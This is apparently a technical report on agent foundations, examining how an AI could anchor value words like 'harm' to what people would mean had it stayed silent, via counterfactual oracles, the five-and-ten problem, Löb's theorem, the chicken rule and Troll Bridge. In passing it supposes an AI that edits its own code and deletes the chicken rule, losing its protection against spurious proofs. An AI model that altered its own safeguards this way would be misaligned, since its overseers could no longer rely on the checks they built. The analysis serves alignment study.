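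For a value word, X could be "people count the AI's plan as harm". Y₁ would be "there was an erasure and people count the plan as harm", and Y₀ would be "there was an erasure and they don't". The second condition holds because X is true whenever Y₁ is, so the AI can't make X less probable than Y₁. But the erasure must remove the AI's influence on language while its other work continues, just as the human's check overrides the robot's wristbands but leaves it serving drinks. That might suit an AI that runs a warehouse and also writes a newsletter, but a chatbot does its work by talking. Its designer would need something like a separate counterfactual oracle to predict how people would use the word, and could then give the chatbot that prediction as its standard.

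The independence condition is also demanding, and the anxious public described earlier would violate it.

### Why random erasure gives the causal figure

In the consent example, a device that erases the output at random leaves the public's forecast and the builders' culture unchanged. The probability that people use "consent" loosely is therefore 0.86, as on the causal reading. Nothing earlier influences the random draw, so conditioning on an erasure gives the same answer as intervening to stop the message. The post *JFK was not assassinated* describes a similar aim for oracles, which is that supposing nobody reads the message should change the oracle's predictions about the future but leave its beliefs about the past mostly unchanged.

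Agents that learn by trying random actions also get the causal answer. Under *epsilon-exploration*, an agent takes each action with some small probability, to learn what follows from actions it would not normally choose. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent gets a reward for taking a 10 and a much bigger one if a predictor expects it to take a 5. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so its forecast doesn't depend on which one the agent takes when exploring. The agent learns that taking the 10 always brings more reward, so it takes the 10 and misses the bigger reward.

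Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the same problem with an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing a one-off. The experiment would then make stealing look profitable, although an agent that stole routinely would not get the job. An erased run is also a one-off. It shows how people talk when an AI they expected to act happens to be silent, which may differ from how they would talk if they knew the AI never acted.

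A designer who prefers the logical figure could announce each erasure before people make their forecasts. People would then forecast no action, and the figure would be 0.46, because a random draw carries no information about the builders. *Predictable Exploration* considers a similar idea, in which agents explore in a way that others can foresee. But if the agent can foresee it too, the probabilities conditional on its other actions may again be undefined or unreliable. With an anchor, the designer could tell the public without telling the AI. People would still know that the AI's silence was temporary and that it would otherwise have acted, so 0.46 is correct only if their usage depends only on the forecast for the current run.

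### How long an erasure must last

If the device erases a single message, people have still read all the AI's other messages. An erasure shows how they would talk without the AI only if it begins at launch and lasts until usage settles, which can take a long time. The word "delve" was still unusually common in podcasts more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Suppose the AI sends a hundred messages in a year and the device erases each with an independent probability of one in a thousand. The probability that it erases all of them is 10⁻³⁰⁰. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, one reader proposes that an oracle should assume all its future answers will be ignored. The reply is that such a run of erasures would probably leave Alice, the person asking the questions, very frustrated, and that her behaviour in this improbable world would then determine every answer. The designer can make a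 year of silence more likely by using one random draw for the whole year, but the silence would frustrate Alice just as much.

A long erasure also changes people's expectations. In the first week they still expect the AI to act, and the figure is 0.86. If they know that a random draw caused the silence, they may gradually stop expecting it to act without learning anything new about its builders, and the figure falls toward 0.46. If they don't know the cause, they may suspect a fault or a scandal, and neither figure applies. The definition of the value word therefore has to specify how long the erasure lasts and what people know about it.

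People may also turn to another AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. During a year of silence, many users would surely switch to a rival's chatbot. If the rival has its own device with the same odds and an independent draw, both are silent in only one run in a million. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that a counterfactual oracle's safety depends on exactly which counterfactual it uses and on how several oracles interact. It also concludes that the counterfactuals we have some idea how to implement are less safe than certain others.

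### If no erasure ever happens

With one draw a year and odds of one in a thousand, there is about a 95 per cent chance that fifty years will pass without an erasure. If "harm" means what people meant by it in the erased runs that have actually occurred, the word will probably have no meaning for those fifty years. If it means what people would probably mean given an erasure, it has a meaning from the start, because this definition requires only that an erasure be possible.

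But until an erasure happens, the AI has nothing to check its predictions against. *Density zero exploration* explains why an agent that makes endless decisions may need exploration probabilities that add up to infinity. If it explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on its nth decision, a false prediction that a good option would turn out badly can keep it from choosing that option. Exploring with probability 1/n would make the sum infinite, but the agent would explore only about 14 times on average in its first million decisions. If each trial takes a year of silence, an AI will never have many to learn from.

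The definition also has to keep working as the AI learns from running. When people reply to its messages, the AI knows the messages were not erased, so conditioning on erasure again means dividing zero by zero. *JFK was not assassinated* describes what happens to an agent that can never give up a false belief. An agent certain that nobody ever assassinated Kennedy would at first dismiss the films as fakes and the body as a double's. As the evidence mounted, it might explain everything by a single undetectable miracle and then make nearly the same predictions as everyone else. Similarly, an AI that kept assuming its messages had been erased while people answered them could conclude that people had somehow read them anyway. It would then mistake usage it had influenced for usage without the AI.

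The post's solution for an oracle is to reset it after each answer. An AI that must work all year can instead use the probabilities it had just before the draw, but these leave out everything it later learns about people. To use that later evidence, the AI needs a causal model that separates the effects of its messages from everything else, as in the twin world.

If the AI has such a model, the designer may not need the device. In Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle, erasures happen only in the planning world, so people can read every answer the oracle gives. A value word defined this way means whatever the model implies about erased runs. No erased run ever occurs, so nobody can check the model against one.

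## The five-and-ten problem and its version for value words

An AI that could read its own code and a complete description of its world could try to prove from these alone, without a causal model, what people would mean by "harm" if it did nothing. This fails once the AI has proved that it will act, because it can then prove anything about what follows from its inaction. The five-and-ten problem explains why it doesn't help to have the AI settle the meaning of "harm" first, before it knows whether it will act.

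### Two programs and two banknotes

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's source code. The world, U, pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent, A, searches for proofs about what each note would bring:

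```
A():  for a fixed time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
      if there is a proof with x greater than y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the proof search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This happens even though the design looks sensible, because it tells the agent to take the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better.

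The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system that includes arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, and write □P for "P is provable in the system". *Löb's theorem* states that if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

For a given system, "if P is provable, then P" means that we can trust the system's proofs of P. Löb's theorem implies that even a sound system can prove this statement only when it can also prove P. For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

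The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then P" is provable too. The system can also check the proof of ψ, so it can prove that ψ is provable. Together these make P provable, and P follows because the system has already proved "if P is provable, then P". This shows that if ψ is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. Hence ψ is provable, and P follows.

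This argument uses only a few properties of provability, and standard logics of knowledge and belief assume the same properties of what an agent knows or believes. The difficulty therefore extends beyond agents that do arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent when the agent can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

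To apply the theorem to the banknotes, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Assume for now that the agent searches long enough to find any relevant proof.

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it returns 5.
2. Since A() = 5, the world returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
3. "A() = 10" is false, and a false statement implies everything, so the second half of P is true as well.
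4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this itself, because steps 1 to 3 require only reading two short programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It can prove this only because it does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a conditional a *spurious counterfactual*. The agent has made no logical error, and thinking for longer would not help it.

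Demski and Garrabrant credit the problem to a 2017 post by Garrabrant and to Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013). Fallenstein credits a concrete example of the mistake to Vladimir Slepnev, who posted it as cousin_it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger.

Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks that it is valid, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. The program looks only for a proof that the action worth 5 is best. If such a proof exists, the agent accepts it and takes that action, which makes the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem the proof does exist, so the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can lead such an agent to choose any action, so it matters who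 or what selects the arguments.

### A value word defined by proof

The following version for value words is an original adaptation of Demski and Garrabrant's programs, not a published result. Let M() be the meaning that people settle on for "harm". M is a vast program that describes the people and their world, including the AI. For each candidate meaning m, let P_m be the sentence

$$P_m:\quad A() = \text{none} \;\to\; M() = m.$$

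The AI's program is:

```
A():  for a fixed time, look for a proof of P_m for any m on a list
      if there is one, take the first such m as the meaning of "harm"
        and carry out the best plan by that meaning
      otherwise, return none
```

This design also looks cautious, because the AI does nothing until it has proved what people would mean if it did nothing. Assume that the best plan always involves doing something, even if only answering a question. Now take any meaning on the list, such as "bodily injury".

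1. Suppose that P_m is provable for this meaning. The AI's search then finds a proof of P_m or of another sentence of the same form. Either way, the AI adopts a meaning and acts.
2. "A() = none" is therefore false, which makes P_m true whatever people mean by "harm".
3. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if P_m is provable, then P_m".
4. By Löb's theorem, P_m is provable.

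The argument works equally well for every meaning on the AI's list, including "any disappointment" and "nothing at all". The AI can therefore prove P_m for each of them, and it adopts whichever it reaches first. Suppose people would have used "harm" for any disappointment had the AI been silent. If the AI tries the meanings one at a time, it will still adopt "bodily injury" if that is first on its list, or conclude that nothing counts as harm if "nothing at all" is first. The same would happen even if people had never heard of the AI and would have used the word in the same way whatever it did.

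Settling the meaning before choosing an action does not help. M() cannot be both "bodily injury" and "any disappointment", so the two sentences together imply that the AI does not return "none". So before the AI has chosen what to do, it can prove that it will act. If a separate program supplied the proofs, as in Slepnev's example, that program could also determine what "harm" meant, and every proof it supplied would pass the AI's check.

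Some agents avoid the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein explains that an agent is safe if it only has to prove that the action it takes is good enough, for example that it yields at least 7. Because the agent does take that action, the "if" part of the sentence it proves is true, so the "then" part is true as well. The problem arises when an agent also reasons about actions it does not take. Fallenstein adds that an agent with a fallback option is vulnerable if it abandons the fallback when it proves that something else is better. The AI with the value word has such a fallback in "none". It cannot reason only about the action it takes, because its goal depends on what would follow from "none", which it does not choose.

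For the same reason, an absurd counterfactual does more damage in a definition than in most choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe a person who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her prediction is silly but harmless, because she still takes the $10. But an AI with a counterfactual anchor relies on its prediction about the untaken option every time it acts.

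### How long the search must be

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while a real AI has to stop searching at some point. A version for limited searches comes from Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □_k P for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and ⊢ for "the system proves". Let p(k) be a sentence about the number k. In the simplest case, the theorem states that if

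$$\vdash \forall k\; \big(\Box_k\, p(k) \to p(k)\big),$$

then there is a threshold k̂ such that

$$\vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\; p(k).$$

The proof follows the steps of Löb's original theorem while tracking proof length in characters. It requires that the system can verify its own proofs without the verification being enormously longer than the proof. Critch expects its length to be roughly proportional to the proof's in practical systems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of the theorem's efficiency assumptions with a proved polynomial bound, which is enough for the proof.

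Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If k is large enough, two copies of FairBot playing each other both find a proof and cooperate. This is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

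The AI with the value word also finds a proof and acts, although readers may expect its search never to get started and the AI to stay silent. To apply the bounded theorem, let A_k be the version of the AI that checks every proof of up to k characters, and let M_k() be the meaning people settle on in a world with that AI. Let p_m(k) be the sentence "if A_k() = none, then M_k() = m". If this sentence has a proof of at most k characters, A_k finds that proof or an earlier one for another meaning, and acts, so the sentence is true because its condition is false. The system can prove this for every k, so by the bounded theorem p_m(k) is provable for every k above some threshold.

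The AI also has to find the proof within its limit. The system can prove the general statement, for all k above the threshold, in some fixed number of characters. Critch shows that applying such a statement to one particular k adds another fixed number of characters plus roughly the number of digits in k. Since k grows much faster than its number of digits, the proof fits easily within a large enough limit.

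The search must therefore be long enough, and the AI must be able to prove that its search covers every proof up to the limit and that finding one leads it to act. The wiki entry *5-and-10* likewise notes that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it can deduce about itself.

Nobody knows how long is long enough for a realistic system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a closely related open problem: given a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P", how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need? It proposes starting with two small programs and recording the lowest limit at which they cooperate.

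An exhaustive search is also infeasible. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters. Real theorem provers search selectively, and an AI that does so may be unable to prove that it would find every proof, which would block the argument above. But as Slepnev's example shows, a program that looks only for certain proofs may find exactly the wrong ones.

The construction is best taken as a test of the definition. If "what people would mean had the AI not acted" is defined as whatever the AI can prove follows from its inaction, even an AI with perfect logic and unlimited time can get an answer that has nothing to do with people.

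### Short proofs that leave people out

We can prove a sentence such as P_m in two ways. In an honest proof, we suppose that the AI is silent and work out how people would then come to use the word. In a spurious proof, we show only that the AI is not silent, which is enough to prove the sentence. Since the AI does act, both kinds of proof reach true conclusions, and we can tell them apart only by their reasoning.

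An agent that checks short proofs first may avoid spurious proofs if its world is simple. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both notes yield, then takes the better note. It takes the $10, because the shortest proof shows directly from U that each note yields its own value.

Making the world harder to predict lengthens the honest proof but hardly changes the spurious one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* illustrates this by adding a long computation to the part of the world program that returns 10. An honest proof that the agent should aim for the 10 has to cover this computation, but the spurious proof in favour of the 5 can leave it out, because it only has to show that the agent never reaches that part of the program.

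Human language is extremely hard to predict. A genuine proof about "harm" would have to derive what millions of people would say to one another during a year without the AI. A spurious proof needs only the AI's own code, so it is about the same length whether M is two lines of text or a description of a whole country.

The spurious proofs for different meanings are also almost identical. Each can show that the AI will act, then add a last line containing the meaning m. If the AI checks proofs in order of length, it will tend to adopt the meaning that takes the fewest characters to write. For example, it would choose "nothing" over "bodily injury", and "bodily injury" over any careful definition.

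Testing the AI's answers may not reveal the fault. Slepnev notes that if the long computation ended in a 0 instead of a 10, the agent might take the correct action because of a spurious proof. An AI could likewise adopt the meaning that people would have settled on, but only because that meaning came first. Its testers would be reassured, even though it would have given the same answer if people had spoken quite differently.

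Scott Garrabrant once conjectured, informally, that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X is false", then Y is a genuine consequence of supposing X. If this were true, proof length could help detect spurious proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against the conjecture by describing a world in which action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10.

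Suppose, reasoning within Peano arithmetic, that the agent takes action 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10, and it also proves, from the agent's program, that the agent takes action 1. Together these amount to a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic must be inconsistent and action 1 yields 0. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" without proving that the agent won't take action 1, so the conditional passes Garrabrant's test. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, and we would naturally say that action 1 would have yielded 10. A proof about what would follow from an AI's silence could mislead in the same way, even if it never used the fact that the AI will act.

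### Giving the world an open argument

The problem disappears if we write what people would mean by "harm" as a function M(a) of the AI's action a, and define "harm" as M(none), what they would mean if the AI did not act. The AI then has to find the m for which "M(none) = m" is true. Only one meaning fits, and the AI cannot make the sentence true by acting, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails at its second step. Choosing between the banknotes becomes equally easy if we write utility as a function U of the action, since U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10.

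Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers this approach for agents that choose between actions. The approach gives correct results if the world is "behavioural", meaning that what happens depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Benson-Tilsen sets it aside because the paper is about understanding agents that can recognise copies of themselves and reason about what the copies will do.

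A value word defined as M(none) needs a similar assumption. People's usage must depend only on the AI's silence, not on whether a fault, a power cut or the AI's own decision caused it. Someone must also have removed the AI from the description of the world and marked the gap. Demski and Garrabrant remark that making such a gap for the agent is most of the work.

The gap may also be in the wrong place. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, writes Newcomb's problem as a program that takes the agent's action as an argument. Inside it, a second program predicts the agent's choice. This predictor always gives the same output as the agent's own program, but its code looks different. Changing the argument doesn't change the prediction, so the agent appears to control only what it does with the boxes. Nesov therefore recommends writing the world as a program with no argument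 and leaving the agent to work out everything that depends on its decision. But this kind of description allows spurious proofs.

In the earlier consent example, M(none) leaves the public's forecast unchanged, so it gives the causal figure, 0.86. To get the logical figure, 0.46, the designer must add a second argument for the forecast and set both to "none". So an open argument prevents false proofs by requiring the designer to decide in advance which parts of the world depend on the AI.

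### If the AI is unsure what it will do

No real AI can be certain of its own actions, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't prevent the problem. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case. Likewise, an AI that is 95 per cent sure its machine is running program A can still prove every P_m on the assumption that it is. The other 5 per cent is little help, because it consists mostly of hardware faults.

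Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs can make the same mistake. In Garrabrant's 2017 version, the agent gets its expectations from a betting market, including bets on what will happen if it takes the $10, which are cancelled if it takes the $5. A trader with most of the market's money bets that the $10 would be worthless. The agent relies on the market's prices and takes the $5, so the trader gets the money back and can make the same bet next time.

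A trader could distort an anchor in this way too, by betting heavily that people would use "harm" only for bodily injury if the AI were silent. Since the AI always acts, nobody settles the bet, and the false price can last indefinitely. The trader would lose money only if the AI were sometimes actually silent, for example because a device occasionally erased its output.

### Whether the agent finds the proof

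The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises a more technical objection. The argument moves from "P is provable" to "the agent will act on P", but the agent acts only on proofs that it finds. If it stops at the first proof that favours either note, it might find one favouring the $10 first. The agent would have to rule this out in advance, and the post argues that it can't. If the agent instead ignores every proof except one of P, the post argues that the result is no longer interesting, because the designer has ensured that the agent takes at most $5.

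This objection does not refute Demski and Garrabrant's example. Their agent takes the $10 by default, so it keeps searching after finding a proof that the $10 is better, but it takes the $5 as soon as it finds any proof that the $5 is better. They admit that this was a slight cheat, since the outcome depends on which note is the default.

The objection is stronger against agents that treat both notes alike. For these agents, Benson-Tilsen points out two steps of the argument that require the agent to know about the order of its search. For instance, the agent must know that it would find a proof that taking the $10 yields 0 before any proof that taking it yields something else.

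Benson-Tilsen also works out how much the order matters for an agent with an oracle that tells it whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first that it can prove. Its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it tries first for each action. It takes the $5 if it first tries 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, but it takes the $10 if it first tries 10 for the $10. Starting with the highest possible payoff for every action guarantees the best choice, but a designer can't do the same for a value word because there is no highest meaning of "harm".

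The value-word argument does not require the AI to know the order of its search. If any P_m has a proof within the AI's limit, the AI finds either that proof or an earlier one for some other meaning, and it acts in both cases. The order affects only which meaning it adopts. Someone who knew the order could predict that meaning without knowing anything about how people talk.

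## Troll Bridge and the attempts to block false proofs

The AI in the value-word example goes wrong because it can prove that it will act, and can then prove anything about what would happen if it stayed silent. Researchers have found several ways to block such proofs, but they were mostly trying to help an agent choose well. A fix that gets an agent to take the $10 may still leave it with false beliefs about what would have happened if it had taken the $5, and a counterfactual anchor depends on beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take.

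### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed the best-known repair, which Benson-Tilsen describes. Before the agent considers payoffs, it searches for a proof, for each action, that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action at once. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the *chicken rule*.

With a sound system, the agent never has to carry out the threat. If the system proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the agent can't use one to show that taking the $10 would gain it nothing.

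An AI with a value word needs the rule only for the option of not acting. As before, M() is the meaning people settle on for "harm", and P_m is the sentence "if A() = none, then M() = m". Like Benson-Tilsen, we assume the agent can find out whether any given sentence has a proof.

```
A():  if there is a proof that A() is not "none", return none
      if there is a proof of P_m for any m on a list,
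        take the first such m as the meaning of "harm"
        and carry out the best plan by that meaning
      otherwise, return none
```

The AI can no longer prove P_m for two different meanings, because the two sentences would together imply that it does not return "none". Suppose people would use the word in the same way regardless of why the AI returns "none", and the system can derive that usage. Then only the correct sentence is provable, and the AI adopts the right meaning. On a real machine, the first search would have to cover longer proofs than the second, because two short proofs of conflicting sentences combine into a slightly longer proof that the AI does not return "none".

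Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. An AI that deleted the rule would lose its protection against false proofs about "harm".

### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats agents with the chicken rule or an equivalent. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and wading through the stream 0.

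Peano arithmetic is almost certainly consistent, so the agent could safely cross. But it decides by looking for proofs of what each option yields. It takes the option with the highest provable payoff and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent can prove that the stream yields 0, so it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields 10.
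3. Crossing can't yield both −10 and 10, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross. But it can also check the proof that crossing yields 10, and work out from the agent's code that the agent does cross. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if C is provable, C is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, C is provable, and the agent takes the stream.

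A reader noticed that the post's version applies Löb's theorem inside a temporary assumption, which is not generally valid. The order of steps above avoids this, because C is trivially true if the agent does not cross.

An agent that acts only on proofs has a good reason to stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects, however, to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. The agent reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

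Some readers argued that the agent is right to expect an explosion, because it would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski compares this to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only a poor player would endanger the queen, and a poor player would bungle the checkmate. Demski grants that a dumb-looking move can be a sign of more dumb moves to come, but considers it a mistake to count this against the move when it looks dumb only because more dumb moves would follow.

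Another reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is correct for an outside observer, but that the agent should not reason this way while deciding what to do. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The observer is using the "if it did" conditional, while an anchor needs the "if it had" one.

### When silence can only be a fault

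The same problem can arise for a value word without a troll. This adaptation of the argument is original to this report. Suppose engineers can read the AI's log. If the chicken rule ever silences the AI, they will see that its reasoning has broken down, the news will spread, and people will start using "harm" for any disappointment. If the AI is silent because it found no proof about the word, people will use "harm" only for bodily injury. Let D be the sentence "if A() = none, then people use 'harm' for any disappointment".

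1. Suppose that D is provable. The AI then has a proof about at least one meaning, so it never reaches the last line of its program.
2. If it is silent anyway, the chicken rule must have silenced it.
3. People then use "harm" for any disappointment. So if D is provable, D is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, D is provable.

The chicken rule allows a proof for only one meaning, so the AI adopts that meaning. The meaning's anchor is how people talk around a broken AI, although this AI has never broken. The anchor that came from hardware faults had the same defect, but a designer could hope to avoid it there by building better hardware, whereas here it can arise even if the hardware is perfect.

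Changing the program's last line doesn't help. Armstrong pointed out that the bridge argument fails if the agent crosses by default, and Demski replied that the troll could then also blow up the bridge whenever the agent reached its default. A different default makes the problem worse for the value word. If the last line sends a stock apology instead of returning "none", only the chicken rule can silence the AI, and D follows directly from the code without Löb's theorem.

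The argument requires that people can tell why the AI is silent. If they can't, their usage is the same whatever the reason, and the chicken rule gives the right answer. But the engineers responsible for an AI that had unexpectedly gone silent would surely look at the log to find out why.

### Agents that weigh the risk

We might expect an agent that uses probabilities to do better. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion, the expected value of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it should cross.

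In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 1 to whatever is provable. Its chicken rule is to cross if the probability that it will cross is zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. Crossing then can't have the higher expected value, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

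This version assumes that the agent knows every consequence of its logic. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a more realistic reasoner, the *logical inductor*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its probabilities behave like prices in a market that no trader with limited computing power can exploit for unlimited profit. *Troll Bridge* states, without proving it, that an agent that uses a logical inductor and sometimes explores at random may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

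A learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs can avoid this failure. If the troll punishes only random exploration, an agent that starts out optimistic about crossing will cross on purpose and keep doing so. Demski does not count the failures of more pessimistic learners as true cases of Troll Bridge, because those failures depend on the learners' starting beliefs.

Random exploration is similar to the chicken rule. An agent can take an action when it has proved that it won't, when the action's probability is zero, when that probability falls below some small threshold, or at random with a small probability. The device that erases an AI's output is like the last method, but its randomness comes from outside the agent. Each method makes the untaken action possible by giving the agent an unusual reason to take it, and people may respond to that reason.

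### Search orders and modal fixed points

Benson-Tilsen proves that only one fixed search order guarantees the best choice, the one that tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. This order works because it contains an implicit chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action yields the highest payoff, so the action would look at least as good as any other.

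In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein show how narrow this protection is. Their method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks which actions provably lead to each one, and picks the first action that does. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. An agent that uses the method to choose its own action takes High. But suppose we use the method to find the best action for a different program, which always returns Low, and we check Medium before High. We can prove that this program does not return Medium, so we can prove that if it returned Medium, it would get 3. The method therefore picks Medium.

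The agent is safe from false proofs when it chooses its own action, because a false proof in favour of an action would lead it to take that action, which would make the system inconsistent. An AI that wants to know what people would mean by "harm" if it were silent lacks this protection, because a false proof about silence would give it a meaning for the word but no reason to be silent.

Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, found a version with no explicit chicken rule. It uses provability logic, a system of rules for reasoning about □. Let A be the sentence "the agent acts" and O the sentence "the good outcome occurs". The simplest agent satisfies

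$$A \leftrightarrow \Box(A \to O),$$

so it acts exactly when it can prove that acting leads to the good outcome. A sentence that satisfies an equation of this kind, in which it refers to its own provability, is a *modal fixed point*. If O is the same sentence as A, the agent acts. If O is impossible, Löb's theorem shows that the agent acts only if its logic is inconsistent. With more options, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows", then takes the action with the best outcome and breaks ties in a fixed order.

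Slepnev at first wrote that this design made spurious proofs impossible, but a reader found that some remain. Suppose the agent faces the two banknotes and breaks ties in favour of the $10. One can prove that this agent takes the $10, and therefore also that taking the $5 would yield 10. The agent still takes the $10, because the false proof only creates a tie. In general, such an agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Another reader concluded that a designer needs to eliminate only "the malignant ones".

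That is good enough for choosing a banknote, even though the agent now falsely believes that the $5 note would have brought it 10. But when an AI's value words are defined by what people would mean had it stayed silent, an equally false belief about silence would give "harm" the wrong meaning.

### Replacing the output

Another repair has the AI construct a second program, A′, which is the same as its own program, A, except that it returns "none" in the situation in question. The AI then works out what people would mean by "harm" in a world that runs A′, instead of supposing that A itself returns "none". Supposing that A′ returns "none" creates no contradiction, because it does, and the AI can't make a claim about A′ true by acting.

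This also removes the false certainty about the bridge. A copy of the agent with a built-in instruction to cross would get 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and the agent can't prove either. A probabilistic agent could then weigh the risk and cross. A troll could still punish the agent by counting a built-in instruction as a dumb reason.

The repair is a causal intervention, since A′ replaces the AI's output with a constant, as interventions do in Sjölander's causal models. It therefore leaves open the familiar question of where to intervene. In the consent example, the answer still depends on whether the public makes its forecast by running A′ or A.

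People who read A′ would find a line that forces it to be silent in one case. They might view an AI with such an instruction differently from one that had judged silence to be best. The same difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with programs that cooperate because it does. An agent that compares versions of itself with different built-in actions will defect. The version built to cooperate would cooperate with anyone, so the opponent would defect against it.

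### Conditional probability without the ratio

Demski looks for a different solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). If the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, it must give probability zero to crossing without one. Under the usual ratio formula, the probability of an explosion given crossing is then 1, which is how the Löbian proof changes the agent's decision.

Demski suggests treating conditional probability as a basic quantity with its own price in the market. A trader could buy a contract that pays out if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes, and refunds the trader if the agent does not cross. If the agent has crossed safely many times, the price can stay low even if somebody proves that crossing implies an explosion. The agent would then cross despite the proof, which breaks the step from "it is provable that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad", so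 Löb's theorem no longer applies and the proof never appears.

Other philosophers have rejected the ratio as a definition of conditional probability, but Demski knows of none who reject it where the condition has a positive probability. *Logical Induction* keeps the ratio and sets every conditional probability to 1 when the condition has probability zero. If an AI gave its own silence probability zero, this convention would make the AI certain both that people would use "harm" only for bodily injury if it stayed silent and that they would use it for any disappointment.

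Demski's contracts would protect an anchor from false proofs, but they would not give the right meaning for an AI that always acts, because nobody would ever settle the bets about what happens when it doesn't act. Demski has not yet built such a market, and thinks it would probably still need the chicken rule, because the contracts are unlikely to give usable prices when the condition has probability zero.

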